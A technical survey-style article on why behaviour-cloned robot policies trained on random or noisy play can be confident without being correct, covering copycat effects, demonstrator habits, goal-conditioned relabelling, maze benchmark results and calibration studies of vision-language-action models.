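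There is direct evidence that some policies replay their training data. In *Demystifying Diffusion Policies*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a diffusion policy to grasp a cup, using 30 demonstrations with the cup in a different place each time. They then scored each output for its similarity to the action sequences in the demonstrations, where 1 means an exact replay and 0.5 means a path halfway between the two closest sequences. The scores were close to 1. When the cup stood between training positions, the policy closely followed one of the four nearest demonstrations rather than blending them. Diffusion policies commonly have over 100 million parameters and learn from 50 to 200 demonstrations, so they have ample capacity to memorise all of them.

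Copying the action from a neighbouring training example is useful only if the demonstrator chose that action sensibly. If the demonstrator chose among four actions at random, the copied action is correct 25% of the time, and finding a closer neighbour does not make it more likely to be correct. With the noisy expert, copying is harmful because it reproduces a single choice instead of using the most common choice across many similar situations. Training past the minimum of the held-out loss can therefore help when the demonstrations are purposeful, but with random play it only makes the policy more confident.

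### Actions that persist

A robot arm given a new random command at every step would mostly tremble, so scripts for random play usually hold each command for several steps (ten in the "explore" data of *OGBench*). This makes the next action easy to predict, even though it was chosen at random.

Suppose a script chooses evenly among K directions and redraws its choice every m steps. One step in m follows a redraw, and a redraw changes the direction with probability 1 − 1/K. So, for a clone that can't tell when the next redraw is due,

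P(next action = last action) = 1 − (1/m)(1 − 1/K)

For four directions and a redraw every ten steps, this is 0.925. Each of the other three directions has a probability of 0.025.

A clone whose input reveals the last action will therefore assign 92.5% probability to continuing in the same direction. This predicts the recordings well, with an average loss of 0.35 compared with 1.39 for a uniform prediction, and it does equally well on new recordings from the same script. Its probabilities are also perfectly calibrated to the demonstrator's actions. But the script chose the direction without regard to any task, so the action is correct only 25% of the time.

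More data only makes the estimate of 92.5% more precise, but sending commands more often raises the confidence. If the script holds each direction for the same length of time but the robot receives five times as many commands per second, m becomes 50 and the confidence rises to 98.5%. The robot moves exactly as before, and the clone has no more information about the task. The same confidence score may therefore mean something quite different on a robot with a faster control loop.

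Two successive camera frames or a measured velocity can reveal the last action even when it isn't an explicit input. If nothing in the input reveals it, the clone's prediction goes back to 25% for each direction.

Persistence also changes how the clone behaves. If the clone samples its actions from its probabilities, it changes direction about once every 13 steps and wanders much as the script did. If it always takes the most probable action, it keeps repeating its first action with 92.5% confidence, even after it hits a wall.

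### Copycat policies

Researchers call this behaviour the copycat problem when it appears in policies trained on expert data. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) illustrates it with a car at a traffic light. The driver brakes for many steps while the light is red, then accelerates when it turns green. A policy that repeats its previous action predicts every step of the recording correctly except the one where the driver switches pedals, but if it were driving, it would never start moving.

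According to Wen and colleagues, a policy learns to copy earlier actions when actions are strongly correlated over time and the policy can easily recover the earlier ones from its input. In persistent random play, actions are strongly correlated by construction, and the policy can easily recover earlier ones whenever its input includes some history or a velocity.

To test their account, they cloned experts on six simulated robots, giving each clone two successive observations. They also trained a separate network to predict the next action from the previous nine. The clones' actions were easier to predict than the experts' on all six robots. For a simulated humanoid, the network's mean squared error was 0.69 for the expert and 0.018 for the clone. Clones whose actions were much more predictable than the expert's also tended to earn less of the expert's reward. Some clones of a running robot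 never moved from their resting position.

A recent flight experiment shows how completely a policy can depend on this shortcut. In *Aero-VPA*, Lee (2026) cloned an expert that flew a simulated quadrotor through forests using information the clone lacked. The clone learned from about 5.5 million frames, and its inputs included the camera image, the goal, the measured velocity and the last velocity command. Its median error on held-out frames from the expert's flights was 0.02 metres per second, but it completed none of its 60 test missions.

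Lee found the reason by swapping one input at a time with the same input from another frame. The expert's commands in two different frames typically differed by 1.13 metres per second. Swapping the last command changed the clone's output by 0.85 metres per second, while swapping the camera image or the goal changed it by only 0.01. The clone was flying through a forest, but its output barely depended on the trees or the destination. When Lee retrained it without the last command, it copied the measured velocity instead and also failed every mission. Lee trained each version only once and tested them only in simulation, but the gap between 0.02 metres per second and zero successes is too large to attribute to an unlucky run.

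With 5.5 million frames, a shortage of data is not a plausible explanation either. Park and Levine ruled it out in their own simulation by training on an endless stream of fresh recordings. Policies that received the last 25 states fitted the demonstrations better than policies that received only the current one, yet they performed worse on the task. Park and Levine offer two possible explanations: copying, or that a longer input can differ from the recordings in more ways, so the policy more often receives inputs unlike those it was trained on. Their experiment doesn't settle which is right.

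All these experiments used purposeful demonstrations. The expert pilot turned because of trees and waypoints, so Lee's clone had useful information in its input and failed to use it. In such cases, preventing the copying can improve a policy. Wen and colleagues, for instance, train the network to discard whatever it retains about the previous action that doesn't help to predict the next one. Random play contains no neglected information about the task, and repeating the last action is the best forecast of what the script will do. Preventing the copying would lower the clone's confidence from 92.5% to 25%, but the clone would still be right only 25% of the time.

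### Habits of the demonstrator

A habit is an action that the demonstrator favours everywhere for reasons unrelated to the task. Suppose random play comes from a drifting joystick that sends the robot left 70% of the time and in each of the other three directions 10% of the time. A clone of this play goes left with 70% confidence in every state. If each direction is correct equally often, left is correct 25% of the time.

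Habits are easy to learn because every recorded step is evidence about them. Ten thousand steps are enough to estimate the 70% preference to within about one percentage point, even if no state ever occurs twice, and more data only confirms it. Ensembles don't help either, since clones trained from different starting weights all learn the same preference and so agree with each other. Held-out recordings contain the habit too, so the loss on them looks good.

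Habits and persistence can both contribute to a clone's confidence. If the drifting joystick picks a direction every ten steps, the clone is 97% confident in going left after a step to the left, and 91% confident in going right after a step to the right. Both numbers are high mainly because the joystick holds each direction for ten steps, and they differ mainly because it is biased to the left.

A script can favour some actions by accident. Park and Levine compared the actions in several robot datasets and found that earlier scripts, and policies trained by reinforcement learning, often push commands to the limits of the allowed range, unlike human demonstrators. One way this can happen is clipping, where software moves any command outside the range to the nearest limit. Suppose a robot accepts commands between −1 and 1, and a script draws random commands from a bell curve centred on zero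 with a standard deviation of 2. About 62% of the draws fall outside the range and are clipped. If a clone divides the range into 20 equal bins, it gives about 33% probability to each of the two end bins, compared with 5% for an even spread. The clone favours full speed in either direction only because the commands were clipped.

Predictable parts of an action can also raise a clone's confidence score when another part is random. For example, a robot arm's command might have seven parts. Six hardly vary in the recordings, because the wrist and gripper stay in their default positions, and the clone predicts each with 95% confidence. The seventh is the direction of movement, which determines whether the arm reaches its target. The script chose it at random from four options, so the clone gives its top choice 25%. Zollo and Zemel's score averages the top probability over the parts, so it would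 be 85% even though the clone is guessing the direction.

Competent movement also makes a clone confident, as a fixed default does. A clone of the randomly steered walking robots in the "explore" data may predict much of the leg movement confidently because the legs follow a regular gait. The clone's confidence about how to walk is justified, but it is not evidence that the robot is walking to the right place.

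### Unfamiliar states

Random play tends to stay close to where it starts. On an open grid, a robot that takes 100 evenly random steps typically ends up about 10 squares away, because the distance grows with the square root of the number of steps. Getting 50 squares away would take about 2,500 steps. Longer recordings therefore extend the explored area slowly, and more recordings of the same length hardly extend it.

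A clone can also leave the explored area through its own behaviour. If the script picks one of four directions at random every ten steps, only about one recording in 262,000 goes straight for 100 steps. A clone that repeats its last action and always takes the most probable action goes straight for 100 steps whenever there is room.

The count-based solution gives every action the same probability in states with no visits, but a neural network has no such built-in rule. *XQCfD* (2026), which describes a way to improve cloned policies with reinforcement learning, warns that a clone's predictions may be far from uniform outside the demonstrated states, because training doesn't define them there. Further training that keeps the policy close to the clone may then encourage bad actions in those states instead of exploration.

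Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a common type of network becomes arbitrarily confident on extreme inputs. A ReLU unit outputs its input if that input is positive and zero otherwise. A network of these units divides the input space into a finite number of regions, and within each region every action's score is a linear function of the input. As an input is scaled up by a factor α, it eventually stays in one region, where the gaps between the scores grow linearly with α. The softmax then gives the highest-scoring action a probability that approaches 1.

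For example, suppose the top action's score is 0.5α higher than each of the other three. Its probability is about 35% at α = 1 and 98% at α = 10. The proof requires only that no two actions have scores with identical slopes in the region. Changing the temperature changes how large α has to be, but doesn't prevent the effect.

How far an input must be scaled up before a network becomes highly confident varies a lot. Hein and colleagues scaled up images of random noise until their networks were 99.9% confident. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 28 for one trained on photographs of house numbers. Pixel values have a fixed range, which most of the scaled images exceeded, so the theorem does not strictly apply to images. It is more relevant to inputs such as joint velocities or contact forces, which can go far beyond anything in the recordings.

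A network can be overconfident even on ordinary images. One trained on CIFAR-10 had an average top probability of 95% on CIFAR-10 test images. The average was 80% on images of house numbers, which belong to none of its ten classes, and 83% on smoothed random noise. Both were far too high, since equal probabilities for all ten classes would have given 10%. Confidence was still higher for a CIFAR-10 image than for a house number 85% of the time.

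Other experiments are more reassuring. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found that predictions often move towards a constant as inputs become less like the training data. This constant is close to the best prediction a network could make without using its input. For behaviour cloning with discrete actions, that would be the overall frequency of each action in the recordings. The pattern held across eight datasets of images and text and three loss functions, but not for every kind of input, such as images altered to fool the network.

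Kang and colleagues also offer an explanation. An unfamiliar input produces weaker signals in the later layers of the network, so the output depends mostly on the bias terms, the constants that each layer adds regardless of the input. In a trained network, those constants alone nearly produce the best fixed forecast.

The two findings are compatible because they concern different kinds of unfamiliarity. The theorem concerns inputs that grow without limit, while the theoretical part of Kang and colleagues' work concerns inputs of limited size. A robot could encounter both kinds. A joint spinning faster than in any recording produces a larger input than usual, while a new room produces a camera image of normal size with unfamiliar contents. Neither group tested cloned policies, so it is uncertain which effect would be stronger in practice.

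If predictions do revert to the overall frequencies in unfamiliar states, the clone's confidence there depends on how often the demonstrator chose each action. A clone of evenly random play would give each action 25%, which is appropriately unsure, while a clone of the drifting joystick would go left with 70% confidence in states that no recording reached.

Diffusion policies may also have a default action sequence. He, Liu and colleagues gave their cup-grasping policy pictures of a cat and a dog instead of its usual view. It still produced a near copy of a stored action sequence, and across various distracting images it fell back on the same one or two sequences. They measured resemblance to stored sequences, not confidence. But if nearly every sample leads to the same fallback, confidence measured by how much the samples vary will be high. In a policy cloned from random play, the fallback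 would be a stretch of random movement.

More random play covers some states that were missing from the data, but it helps less than one might expect. Each new state usually appears only once, with one random action, and a large enough network can memorise that action.

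## Does giving random play a goal make confidence meaningful?

Giving random play a goal makes confidence only partly meaningful. If researchers add a goal to a clone's input, the clone can learn from random recordings which actions tend to lead to that goal. Its confidence then carries some information about the task, but only as a comparison between the available actions. It is not the chance of reaching the goal, and it can be higher for the wrong action.

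### How hindsight relabelling works

Hindsight relabelling treats whatever state a recording happened to reach as the goal it had been pursuing. Suppose a robot wanders at random and ends up beside a window. The recording is poor evidence of how to reach the charger, but it is a genuine example of reaching the window. Training on such recordings has four steps:

1. Pick a recorded state s and the action a that the demonstrator took there.
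2. Pick a later state g from the same recording and label it as the goal.
3. Adjust the network to give a higher probability to a when its input is s and g together.
4. Repeat with other states and other goals.

A recording of 1,000 states contains 499,500 pairs of an earlier and a later state, so a modest amount of play yields many examples. At test time, the user supplies the goal. This method is called goal-conditioned cloning, and its loss is the usual negative log-likelihood with the goal g as an additional input.

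Designers differ in how they pick the goal. Lynch and colleagues cut human play into short windows, typically 32 steps or about a second, and use the last observation in each window as the goal for every action in it. *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* (Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues, 2022) analyses a version in which the goal lies a random number of steps ahead, k steps with probability (1 − γ)γᵏ. The average is about 100 steps when γ = 0.99.

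### The formula for the clone's confidence

A perfect goal-conditioned clone gives each action its share of the recordings of state s that received the goal g. With d(a | s) again as the demonstrator's probability of taking action a in state s, Bayes' rule gives

π(a | s, g) = d(a | s) × P(g | s, a) / P(g | s)

P(g | s, a) is the probability that the demonstrator, having taken action a, is at g at the randomly chosen later moment. Eysenbach and colleagues show that this is a Q-value, the expected future reward after taking an action and then following a given policy. The reward here is 1 − γ for each step spent at g, discounted by γ per step, and the policy is the demonstrator's own. P(g | s) is the average of these Q-values over the demonstrator's actions, which reinforcement learning calls the value V of the state. So

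π(a | s, g) = d(a | s) × Q(s, a, g) / V(s, g)

Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, derives the same result for any method that keeps the successful attempts and imitates them. He writes it with the advantage A = Q − V, which measures how much better an action is than the demonstrator's average:

π(a | s, g) = d(a | s) × (1 + A(s, a, g) / V(s, g))

For example, suppose the demonstrator chooses equally often among three actions. Random play reaches the goal 2% of the time after the first action and 1% of the time after each of the others, so V, the average of these rates, is 1.33%. The first action's advantage is 0.67 percentage points, which is half of V, so its probability rises by half, from 33% to 50%. The clone gives the other two actions 25% each.

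The 50% is not a chance of success, because V divides out the overall level of success:

| Chance that random play reaches the goal after each action | Clone's confidence in each |
|---|---|
| 2%, 1%, 1% | 50%, 25%, 25% |
| 80%, 40%, 40% | 50%, 25%, 25% |
| 0.001%, 0%, 0% | 100%, 0%, 0% |
| 100%, 100%, 100% | 33%, 33%, 33% |

In the third row, the clone has 100% confidence in an action that led to the goal once in 100,000 attempts, because no other action ever led there. In the last row, success is guaranteed, but the clone has only 33% confidence in any action.

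The clone's confidence is still calibrated as a prediction of which action a recording took next. Of the recordings that passed through s and were given the goal g, 50% continued with the first action.

### Distant goals

If the goal is far away, a single random step barely changes the chance that random play will reach it. The Q-values are therefore almost equal, and the confidences stay close to the demonstrator's frequencies.

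Suppose a robot on an open grid takes 100 uniformly random steps and finishes 10 squares to the right of where it started. The chance that its first step went right is 30.25%, compared with 24.75% each for up and down and 20.25% for left. A perfect goal-conditioned clone therefore ranks the correct action first, but with only about 30% confidence. For a goal 100 squares to the right after 10,000 steps, its confidence in going right drops to 25.5%, barely above the 25% it would have without a goal.

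Such small leads take a lot of data to detect. To be 95% sure that the correct action is the most common, the bound used earlier for majority votes requires about 2,700 recordings that start in this state and end at the nearer goal. For the farther goal, it requires about 321,000.

A real network gets far fewer examples than that. Relabelling multiplies the examples, but it also multiplies the situations, since the clone must learn a separate answer for each combination of state and goal. A given camera image and goal image will typically occur together only once, and a network that memorises that recording assigns nearly 100% probability to the recording's first random step, instead of about 25%.

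Russo calculates exactly how much the goal helps. In the three-action example, sampling one action from the clone's probabilities and then playing randomly raises the chance of success from 1.33% to 1.5%, a relative gain of 12.5%. He proves that the relative gain in any state equals the variance of the Q-values divided by the square of their mean. It also equals the chi-squared divergence between the clone and the demonstrator, which measures how much the clone's probabilities differ from the demonstrator's.

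Russo's own example is a choice between two slot machines that pay out 49.5% and 50.5% of the time. A player who chooses evenly at random wins 50% of the time. The clone picks the better machine with 50.5% confidence and wins 50.005% of the time, closing 1% of the gap to the best policy. Russo says this failure is at least visible, because a clone that has gained nothing also looks almost identical to the demonstrator. But his proof assumes exact probabilities, and a network that has memorised its data can differ greatly from the demonstrator without improving at all.

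### Habits remain in the formula

The goal-conditioned clone inherits the demonstrator's habits through the factor d(a | s). The drifting joystick, for example, goes left 70% of the time and in each other direction 10% of the time. If going right makes the goal twice as likely as any other action does, the products of frequency and Q-value are in the ratio 0.7 for left, 0.2 for right, and 0.1 each for up and down. The clone then goes left with 64% confidence and right with 18%. It would favor right only if going right made the goal more than seven times as likely as going left does.

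When random play tends to keep its direction, a turn must improve the chance of reaching the goal by more to become the top action. A clone of the script that redraws its direction every ten steps gives 92.5% probability to continuing and 2.5% to each turn. With a goal as input, the clone ranks a turn first only if turning makes reaching the goal more than 37 times as likely as continuing does.

A designer can remove the habit's effect by training a second clone without goals and dividing the first clone's probabilities by the second's. Eysenbach and colleagues point out that this ratio is proportional to the Q-value. For the joystick, dividing 18% by 10% gives 1.8 for right, and dividing 64% by 70% gives 0.9 for left, which restores the two-to-one ratio between them. These scores are still relative, though, and they still describe what happens when random play continues.

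### When the ranking is wrong

The Q-values in the formula assume that the demonstrator chooses every later action. If the demonstrator has no skill, an action that opens a route requiring skill therefore gets a low Q-value.

Suppose a robot faces two doors. The left door leads to five junctions in a row, each with one exit that leads onwards and three that end the attempt. The goal lies beyond the fifth junction. The right door leads to a lift that takes the robot to the goal 10% of the time, whatever the robot does. Random play tries both doors equally often. It succeeds about 0.1% of the time on the left (one in 1,024) and 10% of the time on the right, so a perfect clone takes the right door with 99% confidence.

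That is the wrong door even for this clone, because it would succeed every time if it went left. At each junction, only one exit ever led to the goal in the recordings, so the clone would take that exit with 100% confidence. The recordings contain everything needed to solve the task, but the clone's confidence in its first choice depends on how random play handled the junctions rather than how the clone would handle them.

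More random play doesn't correct the error, because the 99% is already the value for unlimited data. The clone still improves on the demonstrator. Random play reaches this goal about 5% of the time, while the clone reaches it 10% of the time if it always takes its most probable action and about 11% if it samples. This is consistent with proofs by Eysenbach and colleagues and by Russo that exact conditioning on a single goal never makes a policy worse.

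Repeatedly letting the clone act, recording the results and training on them would eventually fix the ranking. In the new recordings, every attempt through the left door succeeds, so each round multiplies the odds of going left by ten. The clone's confidence in the left door goes from 1% to 9%, then 49%, then 91%. Eysenbach and colleagues show that this procedure leads to the best policy when there is one goal and every update is exact. But it requires new attempts in the world, which a fixed set of recordings can't supply.

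### Averaging over several goals

With more than one goal, repeating the procedure can make a policy worse. Eysenbach and colleagues explain this by splitting the training into two steps. Because relabelling ignores which goal the demonstrator was pursuing, the first step averages its actions in each state across all its goals. The second step reweights the averaged actions by their Q-values for the requested goal. The reweighting always helps, but the averaging may harm the policy more than the reweighting improves it.

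The counterexample has one state, a continuous range of actions and two equally common tasks. Each task's initial policy already favours actions that suit that task. Averaging the policies mixes the two tasks' actions, and the reweighting only partly separates them. The resulting policies get about 13% less reward than the policies that produced the data. A larger network or more data would not help, because the drop comes from the averaged distribution.

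Another of their examples has three actions and three tasks. The first action solves the third task 30% of the time, and the third action solves it 40% of the time. If the averaged data contain the first action in 50% of cases and the third in 25%, the clone's confidences are in the ratio 0.15 to 0.10. It therefore prefers the worse action by 60% to 40%, because the first action was used often for other tasks.

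Averaging is harmless when different goals take the demonstrator through different states, and it can even help when all goals require similar actions. Eysenbach and colleagues tested a correction that removes the averaging step. The median improvement was 3% on a standard set of goal-reaching tasks, 149% when they skewed the distribution of actions, and 62% when they skewed the distribution of goals. They suggest that the standard tasks may be accidentally easy because their data are close to uniform.

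Purely random play has no averaging problem, because the demonstrator had no goals to mix. The problem arises in play that pursues randomly chosen goals, like much of the simulated data in *OGBench*. It can also arise when a clone that handles many goals generates its own training data.

### Lucky outcomes

Some recorded play reaches a goal through luck. Russo notes that choosing successful attempts selects for both good actions and "lucky draws" from the environment, and a clone can copy only the actions.

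With enough data, the formula handles this correctly. The unreliable lift gets only 10% credit, because its Q-value averages over all the attempts that used it. But with little data, a lucky success can look like a reliable one. For example, *OGBench* includes a maze with teleporters that send the robot to one of three exits at random, one of which is a dead end. If the only recording linking a corridor to a goal went through a teleporter and came out at the right exit, a network that memorises the recording will send the robot into the teleporter with near-total confidence.

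Luck can also mislead a clone with unlimited data if the requested outcome is only a stand-in for what the user wants. Russo gives an example with 100 slot machines that pay between 0 and 1. Ninety-nine of them average 0.5 but mostly pay close to 0 or 1. The other averages 0.9 and usually pays close to that. The demonstrator picks each machine with probability 1%.

A user who wants a high average might ask the clone for a payout above 0.8. The good machine's probability then rises to about 3%, if the ordinary machines all have the middle shape in Russo's range. If the user asks for more than 0.99, that probability falls to about 0.2% and the clone becomes more confident in the erratic machines, because they exceed 0.99 about four times as often as the good one does. Russo likewise finds that raising the threshold improves the average payout up to a point and then makes it worse than the demonstrator's.

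### Results in simulated mazes

Park and colleagues tested goal-conditioned cloning and HIQL (hierarchical implicit Q-learning) on simulated four-legged robots in mazes. HIQL learns a value for every pair of state and goal. This value estimates what good continuations achieve rather than what the demonstrator's average continuation achieved. One part of HIQL's policy picks a subgoal a fixed number of steps ahead, and another picks actions to reach it.

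The recordings came from the "navigate" and "explore" datasets described earlier and from a third called "stitch". The stitch recordings are purposeful but short, covering at most four cells of the maze, so a policy has to combine several of them to make a long trip. The table gives the percentage of attempts that reached the goal, averaged over five test goals and eight training runs.

| Maze and data | Goal-conditioned cloning | HIQL |
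|---|---|---|
| Medium, navigate | 29% | 96% |
| Medium, stitch | 45% | 94% |
| Medium, explore | 2% | 37% |
| Large, navigate | 24% | 91% |
| Large, stitch | 3% | 67% |
| Large, explore | 0% | 4% |

Cloning does worst on the explore data, as expected if random steps carry little information about distant goals. *Graph-Assisted Stitching for Offline Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that the explore datasets contain five million steps each, compared with one million for navigate and stitch, so a lack of data does not explain the result. The drop from 45% to 3% on stitch data probably comes instead from relabelling, which pairs a state only with goals from the same recording. In the larger maze, more of the test goals lie beyond the reach of any single recording.

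Later methods do far better with the same explore data. *Diffusion Subgoal Planning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reached 60% in the medium maze and 16% in the large one. *Test-Time Graph Search for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that, in the large maze, adding a graph search at test time raised one policy, SAW, from 2% to 92% and another, GCIQL, from 0.2% to 67%, though a third stayed at zero. The graph-assisted stitching method, which plans over 2,499 states selected from the five million, reached 91%.

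The explore data therefore contain enough information to solve the large maze almost every time, but goal-conditioned cloning fails to use it. The jump from 2% to 92% also suggests that SAW had already learned to make short trips and mainly lacked a way to choose between long routes. None of these experiments recorded the policies' confidence, so the results don't show whether a goal-conditioned clone of random play is confidently wrong or has low confidence and wanders.

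### Sharpening the relative score

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues use the ratio Q/V deliberately, so their method shows it more directly. They train one network to generate subgoals both with and without the final goal as input. A subgoal's probability with the goal, divided by its probability without it, is Q/V for choosing that subgoal, as in the formula for actions. The planner raises this ratio to a power ω, called the guidance scale. At ω = 1 this is ordinary goal-conditioned cloning, applied to subgoals.

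In the three-action example, ω = 1 gives the best action a probability of 50%, twice that of each other action. At ω = 3 this 2-to-1 ratio becomes 8 to 1, and the confidence rises to 80%. At ω = 10 the ratio is 1,024 to 1 and the confidence is 99.8%. Raising ω, like lowering the temperature, increases confidence without adding information.

Moderate sharpening still improved performance. In the largest maze, using navigate data, success rose from 46% at ω = 1 to 69% at ω = 3, then fell to 56% at ω = 5 and 27% at ω = 10. The share of subgoals that were valid and that the robot reached fell steadily, from 69% at ω = 1 to 41% at ω = 10. The ranking of subgoals was evidently good enough that exaggerating it a little helped, but the most strongly favoured subgoals were often ones the robot couldn't reach.

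The same method reached 21% on explore data from the maze with teleporters, compared with 27% for HIQL and 30% for a simpler version of HIQL, although HIQL's results varied so much between runs that the order is uncertain. Zhang and colleagues suggest that relabelling may credit the policy with favourable exits that no action can bring about.

### Why human play works better

Goal-conditioned cloning can work well when the play comes from people. Lynch and colleagues trained a single policy on human play, without task labels, and tested it on their 18 desk tasks. It substantially outperformed 18 separate policies, each trained on expert demonstrations of one task. It was also more robust to disturbances and often retried after a failure.

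Given the formula, a likely reason is that people usually reach the state they are aiming for, so the relabelled goal is often close to the real one. Suppose an operator presses one of three buttons equally often and never misses. For the goal "red light on" and a one-second window, moving towards the red button has a Q-value near its maximum, and moving towards the others has a Q-value near zero. The clone correctly moves towards the red button with almost 100% confidence. Short windows also help, because each action has a large effect on where the arm will be a second later.

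Even with a goal, a clone can divide its confidence between actions that would both work. If an operator is equally likely to place a ball in a cup or toss it in, the clone gives each 50%, although neither is a mistake. Lynch and colleagues deal with such alternatives by adding a "latent plan", a short list of numbers that summarises how the operator got from one state to another. At test time, their policy randomly draws a plan that fits the current state and the goal, then follows it. Given a plan to toss the ball, the policy can be confident in tossing, but that confidence no longer reflects the choice between tossing and placing.

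In *Learning to Play by Imitating Humans*, Dinyari, Sermanet and Lynch (2020) compared human and random data in the same simulated environment. A goal-conditioned policy trained on 32 minutes of human play succeeded in 65.6% of attempts, averaged over the 18 tasks. They then cloned the human play without goals, let the clone play for ten hours, and added those recordings to the training data, which raised success to 74.6%. Adding random exploration instead reduced performance significantly, and adding more reduced it further. The random actions had the same mean and spread as the human ones, so the size of the movements doesn't explain the difference. Dinyari and colleagues point out that random actions are unlikely to produce precise behaviour such as grasping a block or opening a door.

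The quality of the imitation also mattered. Adding ten hours of play from a smaller cloned network reduced success to 54.2%, below the result for human play alone. The extra recordings were all relabelled correctly, in that each one reached its assigned goal.

But purposeful play is not always enough. On the single-block task in *OGBench*, goal-conditioned cloning scored only 6% with skilful scripted "play" data, while GCIQL, which learns Q-values, scored 68% with the same data. The two sets of experiments differ in their networks, tasks and time scales, so they don't show which difference matters most.

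Some randomness in the recordings can even be essential. In a related block-moving dataset, Park and colleagues varied the amount of noise added to a scripted expert's actions. Success dropped from 99% to 6% when they removed all the noise, because the recordings then covered too few states.

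## What do measurements of confidence against success show?

High confidence in the next action does not reliably predict task success, even for policies cloned from skilled demonstrators. No published study appears to have measured this relationship for clones of random play, such as by varying the share of random play in the recordings and comparing the clones' confidence with whether their actions were correct.

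### The closest existing experiments

Research on demonstrations of mixed quality can use "confidence" to describe the recorded data rather than the clone's own probabilities. *Confidence-Aware Imitation Learning from Demonstrations with Varying Optimality* (2021) uses the term for a weight on each recorded state and action, indicating how likely that pair is to occur under a good policy. The weights determine which recordings the clone imitates most closely.

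Studies of chess clones come closer to measuring confidence against success, because a chess program can grade every move. *Maia-2* (2024), which imitates players of many strengths, predicts good moves more accurately than bad ones. The paper attributes this to people generally trying to avoid mistakes, which makes their bad moves more random. *Otter* (2026), a newer clone of human players, underpredicts blunders and favours sensible moves even when the player blundered. Confidence and quality go together in these clones because everyone in the data was trying to win. Random players choose blunders as readily as good moves, so their games would not train a clone to favour sensible moves.

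At the other extreme, the demonstrator is always right. *Learning to Compensate Photovoltaic Power Fluctuations from Images of the Sky* (2018) trains a policy to imitate an optimal controller for smoothing solar power. It groups the policy's predictions by confidence and finds that the accuracy in each group matches the confidence. This is expected in theory, because the policy acts correctly exactly when it matches the optimal controller.

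Training a classifier on partly random labels is the nearest thing to imitating a partly random demonstrator. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (Khan and Misri, 2026) tested a model that reads a message and a question with named options, such as which department should handle a support ticket, and gives each option a probability. About 10%, 20% or 40% of the 2,818 training labels were replaced with a random wrong option, and the model was then tested on clean labels. Accuracy fell from 86.9% without noise by 0.2, 3.4 and 8.7 percentage points. Confidence fell further, so the model went from overconfident to underconfident. Its confidence was about 5 points below its accuracy at the lowest noise level and 24 points below at the highest.

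The noisy-expert formula predicts the same direction. Biased errors also did more damage than evenly spread ones, as expected. When every wrong label went to the option that the model most easily confused with the right one, 20% noise caused a drop of 7.4 points instead of 3.4. But each noisy setting had only one training run, and most labels were still correct in every setting.

Whether a network is overconfident or underconfident also depends on how much it has memorised. According to *ProSelfLC* (2022), networks trained on noisy labels were underconfident until they began to fit the wrong labels. Afterwards they were overconfident on the mislabelled training examples and still underconfident on the correctly labelled ones.

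### An experiment that would fill the gap

A grid maze would be a good setting for comparing confidence with success, because a computer can work out the best action in every square. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) scores agents in grid worlds by the fraction of their actions that are optimal, and also measures the entropy of their choices. On larger grids with more obstacles, accuracy fell and entropy rose. Those agents were language models rather than clones, but the same scoring would work for clones.

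The demonstrator would be the noisy expert, and the experimenter would vary three things:

- the share of random choices, from 0 to 100%, with several values above 90%
- the number of visits to each state, from one to thousands
- the number of steps for which each random choice persists

Random wall textures would make every camera view unique, reducing the visits per state to one. Each combination needs its own clones. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) provides a precedent for this. It retrained a simple classifier at 40 levels of random labelling, up to 5%, and found that certainty and accuracy both fell.

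The earlier derivations give predictions to test. The table assumes four actions, one of them correct, and a network that fits its data closely and receives the last action as input.

| Random share | Visits per state | Steps per random choice | Predicted confidence | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 1 | 100% | 32.5% |
| 90% | thousands | 1 | about 32.5% | nearly 100% |
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 100% | 25% |
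| 100% | thousands | 1 | about 25% | 25% |
| 100% | thousands | 10 | about 92.5% | 25% |

The first two rows have the same demonstrator, but the clone goes from 67.5 points overconfident to 67.5 points underconfident as the visits increase. Its average confidence must match its accuracy somewhere in between, where it would look well calibrated by accident, so the experiment should measure discrimination too. Expected calibration error alone can also mislead when overconfident and underconfident predictions share a bin and cancel. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* gives an example in which this makes the error only 0.003 despite extreme miscalibration.

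The experimenter should also use held-out recordings to test each clone's calibration against the demonstrator's next action. This would help identify the cause of any false confidence, because a clone whose confidence comes from memorising will fail the test, while one whose confidence comes from persistence or habit will pass.

### Confidence before the first action

Zollo and Zemel made the fullest measurements of confidence against task success. They tested four vision-language-action models on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks such as putting a bowl on a plate. The models had learned from purposeful demonstrations of these tasks. Zollo and Zemel ran each model on four LIBERO suites of ten tasks, with 50 starting positions per task, for 500 trials per suite. They also ran two compressed versions of one model, OpenVLA, on three of the suites, which brought the total to 22 combinations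 of model and suite.

The averaged token probability was measured before the robot moved. The table gives the success rate and the expected calibration error for the uncompressed models.

| Model | Spatial | Object | Goal | LIBERO-10 (long tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 82.8%, error 0.088 | 88.0%, error 0.060 | 75.8%, error 0.151 | 53.2%, error 0.381 |
| MolmoAct | 86.0%, error 0.113 | 93.6%, error 0.046 | 84.6%, error 0.129 | 77.2%, error 0.175 |
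| NORA | 89.4%, error 0.099 | 96.0%, error 0.210 | 88.0%, error 0.065 | 67.4%, error 0.184 |
| UniVLA | 97.2%, error 0.162 | 96.2%, error 0.082 | 95.8%, error 0.116 | 93.2%, error 0.134 |

For OpenVLA and MolmoAct, the calibration error falls steadily as success rises. This can happen even if a model's confidence doesn't change with its success rate. OpenVLA behaved much like a policy that is always about 91% confident, whether it succeeded 88% of the time or 53%. If it had reported 91% confidence on every trial, its Brier scores on the four suites, from left to right, would have been 0.149, 0.107, 0.207 and 0.392, close to the measured scores of 0.150, 0.108, 0.207 and 0.398. Its calibration looks good on the Object suite mainly because its success rate there happens to be close to 91%.

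Zollo and Zemel ran a similar check by replacing each trial's confidence with the average for that model and suite. The Brier scores generally changed little, though the negative log-likelihood changed more in several cases. They conclude that the match between average confidence and average success explains only part of the pattern.

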